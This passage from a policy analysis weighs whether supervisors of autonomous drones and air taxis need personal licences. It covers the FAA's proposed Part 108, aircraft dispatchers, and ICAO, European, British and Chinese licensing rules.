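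Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says the company would judge whether an operations supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise to qualify. Flight coordinators would have to meet a more specific requirement of five hours of experience in the previous 12 months with the same make and model of drone. New coordinators could get those hours under another coordinator, the operations supervisor or anyone else the company considers qualified. The company would therefore choose the trainee and the trainer, and decide when the training was complete.

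Five hours is far less than the 250 that a commercial aeroplane pilot needs, but all five would be on the drone the coordinator will oversee. A bigger weakness is that almost nothing is likely to go wrong in that time. If a delivery takes ten minutes, five hours covers 30 flights. The starting case of the earlier accident calculation assumed that one flight in 100,000 needs human judgement, and at that rate only about one trainee in 3,300 would see such an event. Staged failures would teach much more, so a coordinator's competence would depend heavily on what the company added to the five hours.

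Companies would also have to train their staff in a list of subjects, many of which the Part 107 test already covers. Someone who has passed that test would get no automatic credit for it, though an employer could choose to give some.

The only remaining government check on each person would be a background investigation, including fingerprinting, by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also runs airport security. This might identify someone who wanted to misuse a drone, but not someone who was bad at the job.

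Some drones might not need a flight coordinator. According to DroneXL, a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions called for it, and Crowell & Moring likewise say companies would appoint coordinators "as needed". If the FAA accepted instructions without a coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody watching it, and the question of a remote supervisor's qualifications would not arise.

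### A drone that nobody can steer by hand

The FAA's central claim, as DroneXL quotes it, is that airman certification is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS" (uncrewed aircraft systems). The FAA argues that the pilot of a crewed aircraft keeps the flight safe from the cockpit, whereas drone companies increasingly rely on technology to keep flights safe.

The FAA's proposed design rules include a requirement called simplified user interaction, which would prohibit sticks, throttles, rudder pedals and the hand controllers that hobbyists use. A coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as a new heading, altitude or speed. The drone would have to stay stable by itself in bad weather and after equipment failures, and would need backups for its propulsion and electrical power. The uncrewed helicopter on Penn State's course page could not qualify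 because its operator has to land it by hand if satellite positioning fails.

Within these limits, the evidence from simulators supports the FAA's position on handling skills. Pilots most clearly outperformed non-pilots at steering, which a flight coordinator could not do under Part 108. But the coordinator could still order headings, and in Williams's experiment pilots who did so kept closer to the route than non-pilots. The software would normally hold the route, so this advantage would matter mainly when the coordinator had replaced the planned route with their own heading.

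If software is to replace a person's skill, the FAA has to know that the software works. DroneXL reports that a drone would need 150 hours of test flights without a failure that leads to unsafe conditions. That sounds demanding, but it rules out only a high failure rate. When something has not happened in n hours, the highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

maximum rate = 3 ÷ n

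For 150 hours, this gives one unsafe failure every 50 hours, or one in every 300 ten-minute deliveries. The true rate could be far lower, and manufacturers would also have to show that their designs meet technical standards. But the test flights alone could not show that failures are rare enough for the coordinator's judgement not to matter.

### Permits, certificates and the 1,320-pound limit

Part 108 would create two levels of approval, both issued to the operator, usually a company. Permits would cover simpler flights, last two years and limit the number of drones. Certificates would cover flights that are riskier because of the drone's size, weight or speed, or the size of the fleet. The FAA would issue certificates only after a thorough review, and would also require the company to develop a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing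 risks.

The limits depend on the type of work and on how many people are nearby. Pilot Institute describes five categories of population density. Category 1 areas are more than a mile from any group of ten or more people. Category 3 areas have a group of at least 25 within a mile, and Category 4 areas have a group of at least 100 within half a mile.

| Type of flight | With a permit | With a certificate |
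|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 drones of up to 55 pounds, up to Category 3 | Drones of up to 110 pounds, no general fleet limit |
| Farming | 10 drones of up to 1,320 pounds, Category 1 only | Drones of up to 1,320 pounds, up to Category 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 drones of up to 110 pounds, up to Category 3 | Drones of up to 1,320 pounds, up to Category 4 if over 110 pounds |
| Recreation | 1 drone of up to 55 pounds, up to Category 3 | Not available |

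The heaviest drones could do far more damage than anything that flies under Part 107. A 1,320-pound drone would have 24 times the kinetic energy of a 55-pound one if both flew at the proposed top speed of 87 knots. For many years 1,320 pounds was also the weight limit for most American light-sport aeroplanes, which have at most two seats and whose pilots need at least 20 hours of flying. The FAA can reply that a drone has nobody aboard, and that the heaviest ones would stay in Category 1 unless the company held a certificate. Part 108 would not allow any drone to carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025), so it would not settle who may supervise an air taxi.

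The FAA would examine the company more closely as the risk rises, but it would never examine the coordinator. Someone overseeing a 1,320-pound survey drone half a mile from 100 people would need the same five hours as someone overseeing a small delivery drone in the countryside. The company's approved training programme might demand much more of the person overseeing the survey drone, depending on what the FAA insisted on when it reviewed the programme.

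### Is the company's responsibility enough?

The FAA calls its approach corporate responsibility. The government tests individuals who buy drones because they may have nobody to train them, but it can hold a delivery company responsible for its staff because the company has managers, manuals and an approval it could lose. This is a better argument for dropping the knowledge test than automation is, because the company would check its staff's knowledge in the government's place.

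Relying on company oversight instead of a personal certificate does not work for recreational flights. Under Part 108, a hobbyist could fly a 55-pound drone up to ten nautical miles away without an operations supervisor, an operations manual or the five hours' experience. The FAA itself says that Part 107 has to test this kind of individual. The drone's automation reduces some of the risk, but no company is responsible for the rest.

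Even when a coordinator works for a company, a personal certificate provides safeguards that the employer may not. Without one, the FAA would have nothing to suspend if a coordinator repeatedly ignored warnings, and the coordinator could move to another company that knew nothing about it. In the commentary *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, asks for greater accountability for anyone entrusted with operational decisions. The FAA can answer that a company has a strong reason to remove careless people because it could lose its whole operation. That reason is weaker when the carelessness saves money, for example when a coordinator keeps deliveries going in doubtful weather. A personal certificate might make the coordinator more willing to refuse to continue, although the experiments on accountability and automation bias had mixed results.

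A test would also cost little. The Part 107 test costs about $175, so at that price a company would pay $35,000 to test 200 coordinators. The best argument against using the existing test is that it was written for people who fly small drones within sight, so it would poorly measure whether someone can oversee 20 drones that avoid other traffic automatically. The FAA would have to write a new test, and a single one might not suit coordinators of both crop sprayers and parcel drones. But the FAA already accepts that coordinators need to know many of the subjects in Part 107, so it could at least test those.

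### What the public comments were about

The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The fiercest dispute was about right of way. Drones must currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except in areas such as those around airports. Pilot Institute reports strong opposition from AOPA and EAA, two associations of private pilots and aircraft owners, and from labour coalitions.

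Pilots who spray crops have particular reason to worry because they fly at the same low altitudes as the drones. Their association, the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions severely endanger low-flying crewed aircraft. The NAAA also told its members that the new roles would not require airman certificates.

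Requiring coordinators to be pilots would do little to reduce this danger. A coordinator watching from an office can't see an aircraft that neither broadcasts its position nor appears on the drone's sensors, whatever licence they hold. A pilot may know that a spray aircraft flies low and turns sharply at the end of each field, and might route drones around it, but better sensors or a different right-of-way rule would protect the spray pilot more. Furchtgott-Roth, in a supportive comment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answered the safety objections by citing the proposal's wide safety margins and overlapping protections. That answer depends on the drones being able to detect other aircraft, and in most areas Part 108 would not require them to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting.

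People who trained in traditional aviation raise an objection closer to the licence question. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* points out that flight coordinators would not need an instrument rating, which pilots need to fly in cloud. This objection to Part 108 is fairly weak, because coordinators could not steer the drones by hand and the drones would stay below about 400 feet, far lower than the Predators for which the US Air Force needed instrument-rated people.

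Drone companies mostly want to escape the present patchwork of waivers and exemptions. AUVSI, the industry's main American association, says in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the patchwork has made it hard to expand. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) expects routine BVLOS flight to benefit emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the safety design is right. These are good reasons to have one standard rule, but not to leave a test out of it, since the FAA could issue the same permits and still require coordinators to pass one.

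Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes a change from individual licences to recurrent training for each role. Recurrent training on a company's own drones could be more useful than a general exam, because people forget what they do not practise. But courses could differ greatly between companies, and a new employer would have no common standard for judging what an applicant had learned.

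### The aircraft dispatcher as a middle course

The United States already certifies aircraft dispatchers, who share responsibility for airline flights but don't have to be pilots. Under the FAA's *Part 121*, the rules for airlines, the dispatcher on the ground and the captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a scheduled flight. The dispatcher then monitors the flight, passes on safety information, and cancels or replans it if the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely.

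Most of a dispatcher's work resembles remote supervision. A dispatcher follows several aircraft at once, never touches the controls, and has to judge weather, fuel and alternative airports from a screen. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. Part 65* lists the requirements for the dispatcher certificate, which are far stricter than those proposed for flight coordinators.

| Requirement | Aircraft dispatcher | Part 108 flight coordinator |
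|---|---|---|
| Federal certificate | Yes | No |
| Learning to fly | No | No |
| Training or experience | An approved course of at least 200 hours, or two years of relevant work | Company training and 5 hours with the same model |
| Tests | A knowledge test and a practical test | None by the government |
| Minimum age | 23 | No age associated with a certificate |
| Normal limit on a working day | 10 hours | 14 hours |

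The knowledge test for dispatchers covers weather, navigation, air traffic procedures, aerodynamics, human factors, decision-making and crew resource management. These subjects are close to the parts of airmanship that remain useful to a remote supervisor. The dispatcher certificate requires far more than the Part 107 test but no flying. Airlines must also have dispatchers observe flights from the cockpit for at least five hours a year, so they learn something about how pilots work.

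Unlike a flight coordinator, who has only the software, every airline dispatcher works with a captain who can reject a bad plan, see the weather ahead and take over when something breaks. The dispatchers' record therefore cannot show that someone with their training could safely look after an aircraft alone. However, a Part 108 drone has no one on board who could be hurt, while an airliner may carry hundreds of people.

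A full dispatcher's course would be excessive for someone who oversees small parcel drones over farmland, but it is easier to justify for the heaviest drones near groups of people. The FAA could write a shorter course, with a knowledge test and a simulator test in which an examiner chooses failures the candidate has not rehearsed.

The proposed limit would also let a company give a coordinator a 14-hour day, longer than an airline can normally give a dispatcher, even though the coordinator may have nobody else to catch a mistake. Coordinators would not necessarily spend all 14 hours in front of a screen, and they could work no more than 50 hours a week.

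### What delivery companies' records can show

Since 2019, companies have delivered packages by drone under Part 135, the rules for charter flights and other small commercial carriers. Part 135 normally requires the pilot in command to hold at least a commercial pilot certificate. The FAA has adapted its requirements to drones through exemptions for individual companies, so there has been no single standard for delivery staff. But the law requires an airman certificate of some kind, so the person in command has had to hold at least a remote pilot certificate.

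The companies' safety record therefore comes from flights overseen by certificate holders. If the record is good, it is evidence that the drones' design and the companies' procedures are safe, and perhaps that the people overseeing the flights need not be commercial pilots. It cannot show that the flights would have been as safe if nobody had held a certificate.

Even a record with no accidents would be weak evidence of the staff's skill, because they so rarely have to act. At the invented rate used earlier, a million deliveries would produce ten events that need human judgement. If certificate holders handle 90% of such events successfully and other people handle 80%, a company would have about a 35% chance of getting through all ten without an accident using certificate holders, and about an 11% chance using other people. A million deliveries without an accident would therefore favour certificate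 holders only slightly, and people without certificates could achieve it by luck.

Accidents are also hard to attribute to the supervisor. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in succession in Tolleson, Arizona. When drones share software and maps, a single detection gap can bring down more than one. A supervisor who saw the first drone fail might save the second by ordering it to hold, but that would require a prompt alert, enough time and a command that works, none of which flying experience would provide.

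Part 108 could produce better evidence on whether licensing affects safety. Companies would report their total flying every month and certain safety events separately, so the FAA could calculate the rate of these events. If the FAA also asked whether each flight coordinator held a pilot licence, a remote pilot licence or neither, and how many flights each group oversaw, it could compare the groups' rates on the same drones. It would have to compare similar routes, because companies might give the hardest ones to their most qualified people.

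### Waiting for the final rule

Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. Ryan reported that, as of 3 December, the text was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July. The FAA had already missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal itself.

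The personnel rules may still change. When the FAA completed Part 107, for example, it set the minimum age at 16 instead of the 17 it had proposed. But there is little sign that it is reconsidering its proposal to drop the personal certificate. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November expected the final rule to be only a starting point for large-scale commercial flights.

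If the FAA adopts its proposal, it will stop issuing BVLOS waivers under Part 107. Remote pilots who rely on those waivers will have to fly under a Part 108 permit or certificate instead, and their employers will decide how much their personal licences count.

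## Licensing rules and proposals for air taxis and large cargo aircraft

The international standard for large uncrewed aircraft requires a remote pilot licence, but applicants do not need to have flown from a cockpit. European law provides for licensing the remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft that carry people, and Britain plans to adopt the international licence. China already allows paid flights in a pilotless passenger aircraft, after approving the aircraft and the companies that operate it. None of these arrangements clearly establishes what a supervisor who cannot steer the aircraft should be required to know.

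### What changes with passengers, weight and controlled airspace

If a failing battery forces an air taxi down in an empty field, its passengers may die, whereas a parcel drone's operator would lose only the drone. Heavier aircraft are also more dangerous to people below. A Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane often used for cargo, can weigh about four tonnes, so it has roughly 160 times the kinetic energy of a 55-pound drone at the same speed. Passengers and weight make each accident avoided in the earlier calculation more valuable, but they do not make pilots any better at avoiding accidents.

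A rough calculation suggests that the risk to passengers could justify paying more for licensed pilots to supervise air taxis. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing a crash that would kill four people is worth about $52 million. Suppose a licensed pilot costs $60 an hour more than another supervisor (an invented figure) and watches three half-hour flights at a time. That is six flights an hour, or $10 extra per flight, which would be worthwhile if pilots prevented at least one such crash in every 5.2 million flights. The extra pay would be much harder to justify for parcel drones, which carry no passengers. It would also be poor value for air taxis if better training could make non-pilots equally safe for less money.

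Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart in controlled airspace by giving instructions, and large aircraft usually follow instrument flight rules (IFR), which let them fly through cloud. A remote supervisor has to understand each new instruction, repeat it correctly and make the aircraft comply before the aircraft gets too close to an airliner. Someone overseeing a delivery drone below 400 feet rarely has to do this.

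Supervisors in controlled airspace therefore need to know instrument procedures well, but they can learn the theory without flying. Australia's regulator accepts either a pilot licence or an air traffic control licence as proof that an applicant knows the theory required for its remote pilot licence, according to *RPAS Pilot Training and Certification* (2025), an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary.

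### The international remote pilot licence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards that countries use for international flights. ICAO's *Annex 1 — Personnel Licensing* (2022) sets out a remote pilot licence for international flights under instrument flight rules. The licence covers remotely piloted aeroplanes, rotorcraft and several other categories, including powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings, as many air taxis do.

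| Part of the licence | What ICAO requires | Could a supervisor who cannot steer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 18. For international commercial flights, under 60, or under 65 if there is more than one pilot | Yes |
| Knowledge | Up to 38 topics, including weather, IFR procedures, radio phraseology and failures of the control link | Yes |
| Training | An approved course with an instructor, covering every phase of flight, emergencies and recovery from dangerous attitudes | Only partly |
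| Skill | A demonstration of competencies approved by the national authority | Depends on the competencies |
| Flying hours | No fixed number | Yes |
| Medical fitness | Class 3, or Class 1 where the job demands it | Yes, if healthy enough |

The annex does not require the applicant, or even the instructor, to have flown a crewed aircraft. Students do all the required practice on the uncrewed aircraft and its ground station, or on a simulator that the authority approves. The length of the approved course determines how many hours they fly. The annex is stricter for balloon pilots, who need at least 16 hours.

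SKYbrary quotes Denis Jauvin, an ICAO official, as saying that the basic framework of ICAO's licence is the commercial pilot licence, with a Class 3 medical and competency-based training. ICAO's Class 3 is its standard for air traffic controllers and differs from the American third-class certificate. In competency-based training, students finish when they can do the job rather than after a set number of hours. Nicole Barrette, also of ICAO, said this approach was better suited to such a varied and fast-changing kind of flying.

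This approach fits the simulator evidence fairly well, since half an hour of varied practice helped airline pilots more than their thousands of earlier hours. But it leaves the national authority to decide whether candidates must handle failures they have not rehearsed.

The licence is a poor fit for Wisk's supervisors in one respect. The course must include recovering an aircraft that has pitched or rolled dangerously, which nobody can practise on an aircraft that accepts only commands such as "divert" or "land". According to SKYbrary, ICAO treats remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft as different kinds of uncrewed aircraft. ICAO's 2017 plan for international remotely piloted flights deliberately left out fully autonomous aircraft, domestic flights and passenger flights without a pilot aboard. A pilotless air taxi crossing a city would be outside the plan on at least the last two grounds.

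ICAO lets authorities limit a remote pilot's licence to part of the job, such as the cruise phase of a flight. An authority could similarly create a rating for people who supervise autonomous aircraft, replacing the handling exercises with tests of when to divert, when to land and when not to intervene.

ICAO announced in 2024 that international flights would need a licensed remote pilot, an airworthy aircraft and a certificated operator, so a company's approval would not replace the pilot's personal licence. Under Part 108, by contrast, the FAA would rely on the company to qualify its own staff.

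Countries must write ICAO's standards into their own law or tell ICAO how their rules differ. ICAO's *Amendment No. 175 to Annex 1* (2018) set November 2022 as the licence's starting date, although the CAA's *Safety policy and legislation project tracker* describes the requirement as applying in 2026. The matching rules for operators were due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, an article in ICAO's magazine.

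### Europe

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk and puts the riskiest in a "certified" category, which includes any uncrewed flight that carries people. SKYbrary also lists flights over crowds and flights carrying dangerous goods that could seriously harm others in an accident. An authority can also put a heavy cargo flight in this category if other measures would not reduce the risk enough.

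An early prototype of the EU rules, quoted in SKYbrary's *UAS Rules and Guidance*, required a licensed remote pilot for every certified flight because of the risks involved. The adopted regulation, in its current form (EUR-Lex, 2025), requires the licence only "where applicable". This wording could allow for an aircraft with no remote pilot, but it leaves unclear whether someone who can only order a diversion counts as a remote pilot.

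The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the rules, puts the requirement more simply in its training slides. *Training requirements in the specific category* gives air taxis and freight transport as examples of certified flights and pairs them with a "licensed crew".

EASA has said less about what the licence should contain. Its 2023 formal opinion, *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones*, proposed rules for air taxis with a pilot aboard and for the airworthiness of certified drones, but did not cover remote pilots' licences. JAA TO, a European training organisation, bases a course on ICAO's licence and refers to "envisaged" European rules in the course description.

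If EASA follows ICAO, remote pilots will not need to have flown from a cockpit. SKYbrary reports that Henri Rodenburg, an EASA licensing official, described the remote pilot as a new category of aviation professional. Rodenburg wanted a single licence for all kinds of remote flying, with a practical test of whether candidates could carry out the procedures for advanced flights. This supports testing people on the uncrewed aircraft, because a cockpit licence would be at best an indirect measure of their ability to operate it.

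### Britain

Britain's first air taxis will have pilots on board. The government wants them to start flying in 2028, and the CAA plans to use existing aviation rules where possible, according to sUAS News' *Sky-High Ambitions* (2026). The CAA's consultation on the plans drew only 28 responses, 85% of them positive. The government's work plan, quoted by the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, includes trials in 2026–27 to develop pilot licensing policy.

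The CAA has several levels of remote pilot certificate for uncrewed aircraft. The highest, Level 4, covered flights in controlled airspace. Its syllabus, in the CAA's *Appendix A*, used simulators to teach instrument departures and arrivals and coordination with air traffic control. The CAA evidently thought people could start learning these skills on the ground.

In a September 2025 consultation, the CAA (2025) proposed to abolish Level 4 because it overlapped with ICAO's licence. It intended to create a British remote pilot licence that followed Annex 1, for work that needs more competence and international recognition. That December, the CAA decided to abolish Level 4, although no replacement was ready. Earlier that year, it had recorded in its project tracker that Britain had no system for issuing ICAO's licence, which ICAO's auditors had also noticed.

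In the same consultation, the CAA proposed merging the aeroplane and rotorcraft certificates at Levels 2 and 3, because software had made the differences in manual control much smaller. The FAA used a similar observation to argue against any personal certificate for flights under Part 108. The CAA's conclusion follows more closely from the evidence. If software does the steering, an examiner can stop testing how people steer each type of aircraft but still test their judgement and knowledge of the rules.

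A personal certificate also lets the CAA consider a person's character. The CAA's *AMC1 Article 8(2) Remote Pilot Competence* says the regulator must be satisfied that certificate holders are honest and consistently follow the rules. These traits are separate from flying ability and could matter when a supervisor has to report a mistake that their employer would rather ignore.

The Law Commission recommends that remote pilots of air taxis hold licences modelled, "as far as appropriate", on those of on-board pilots. This would go further than ICAO's standard because it covers domestic passenger flights. The recommendation is not binding, and its wording leaves the CAA to decide whether remote pilots need any cockpit training.

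### China's pilotless sightseeing flights

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is a small electric aircraft that carries passengers but no pilot. In March 2025 China's aviation authority, the CAAC, gave two companies the country's first certificates to operate autonomous passenger drones commercially. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2025), the certificates confirm that the operation meets safety standards and let the companies fly in approved areas.

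These flights are much simpler than an air taxi service. EHang says the first certificates cover sightseeing flights that take off and land at the same place. They are classed as "human-carrying" rather than passenger transport, so the companies can cancel them for bad weather without disrupting a timetable. A supervisor has fewer diversions to consider and less commercial pressure to fly. The CAAC has therefore limited how much judgement the job needs, at least for now. EHang plans to add flights between different sites, which would make choosing an alternative landing place more important.

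People on the ground still take part in the operation. A paper that China submitted to the ICAO Assembly lists the special conditions for approving the EH216-S, which include sections on the remote crew's interface, the data links and the ground control station. These requirements cover the equipment but not the people who use it.

China's general drone regulations, in force since January 2024, require a state-issued operator's licence, but not a crewed pilot licence, to control most drones above the lightest classes. The EH216-S weighs about 620 kilograms, well within the range that requires a licensed operator, but EHang's account of its certificates does not cover its ground crews' licences. The Chinese flights are therefore evidence that a regulator will accept passengers without a pilot aboard, but not that it will accept a remote crew without personal licences.

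### Who would supervise the first American flights

Under American law, licensed pilots will probably command the first flights of large uncrewed aircraft. The person in command must hold an airman certificate, and neither Part 107 nor the proposed Part 108 would cover an air taxi or a large cargo aircraft. That person would therefore need an ordinary pilot licence unless the FAA grants an exemption or creates a new certificate.

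Reliable Robotics, a California company, could work within this law fairly easily. It is automating the Caravan for cargo flights and calls the person on the ground a remote pilot. In 2023 it flew a Caravan with nobody aboard while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. If each remote pilot oversees one aircraft at a time, hiring licensed pilots need not cost much more than putting them in the cockpit, and the company can still save money because pilots can switch between flights without traveling to another airport.

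Wisk has more to gain from a new credential. It calls its staff multi-vehicle supervisors and presents the job as a new role in aviation. When Wisk says a wheelchair user could do the job, it assumes that supervisors would not have to meet an airline pilot's medical standard. Until the FAA decides what the new role should require, Wisk could still use licensed pilots, who would satisfy the law and might bring useful judgement.

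The FAA's 2026 air taxi trials with state and local governments include both remotely piloted flights and flights with a pilot aboard. The legal requirement for an airman certificate still applies in these trials. As with the delivery companies' records, good results from flights supervised by licensed pilots would not show that people who have never flown could safely supervise a later service. The FAA could learn more about that by having non-pilots supervise simulations of the same flights, with the same failures.

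### What pilots' unions and developers argue

The Air Line Pilots Association, North America's largest pilots' union, wants to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit of every airliner. Its most persuasive reason is that a crew on board can still act when the radio link or a sensor fails. In 2010, for example, a Qantas crew tested how their damaged aircraft handled before landing it.

The risk of a lost link is a much better argument for having pilots on board than for having licensed pilots on the ground, because without the link a former airline captain in a ground station is as powerless as anyone else. The union has also argued that people who fly large drones among airliners should meet training standards comparable to those of airline pilots. Passengers on the airliner did not choose to share the sky with a less qualified crew, and controllers need everyone to understand an instruction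 in the same way. A demanding remote pilot licence could address much of this concern without requiring any flying from a cockpit.

Developers reply that pilots cause accidents as well as prevent them. Reliable Robotics argues that its system can prevent two common kinds of fatal accident in small aircraft: losing control, and flying a working aircraft into the ground. If it can, cargo flights may become safer even if remote pilots handle some rare failures worse than a crew on board would. That is a good reason to let software fly the aircraft, but it has little bearing on whether the supervisor should be a pilot, since the software would prevent the same accidents either way.

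Both sides also have money at stake, since unions want to protect their members' jobs and developers want cheaper staff who can each watch several aircraft. A regulator could test their claims separately by first checking whether the aircraft is safe without a pilot on board, then comparing how well pilots and well-trained non-pilots make the decisions left to the remote supervisor.

### How the requirements compare

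| Aircraft and flights | Authority | Personal credential | Is crewed flying required? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft on international IFR flights | ICAO | Remote pilot licence | No | International standard, which countries apply through their own law |
| Uncrewed air taxis and other certified flights | European Union | Remote pilot licence "where applicable" | Not specified | Law, but EASA's 2023 opinion did not cover the licence's contents |
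| Air taxis with a pilot aboard | CAA | Pilot licence, with details to be developed | Yes | Planned for 2028 |
| Uncrewed aircraft on advanced flights in controlled airspace | CAA | Remote pilot licence based on ICAO's | No, if it follows ICAO | Planned |
| Uncrewed air taxis in Britain | Law Commission | Licence modelled on those of on-board pilots | Not specified | Recommendation |
| EHang's EH216-S on sightseeing flights | CAAC | Operator's licence under the general drone rules; EHang does not name its crews' credential | No | General rules are law; two operators certificated in 2025 |
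| Uncrewed aircraft too large for Part 107 | FAA | Pilot licence, unless the FAA grants an exemption | Yes, by default | Law |
| Drones of up to 1,320 pounds without passengers, under Part 108 | FAA | None; company qualification | No | Proposed |
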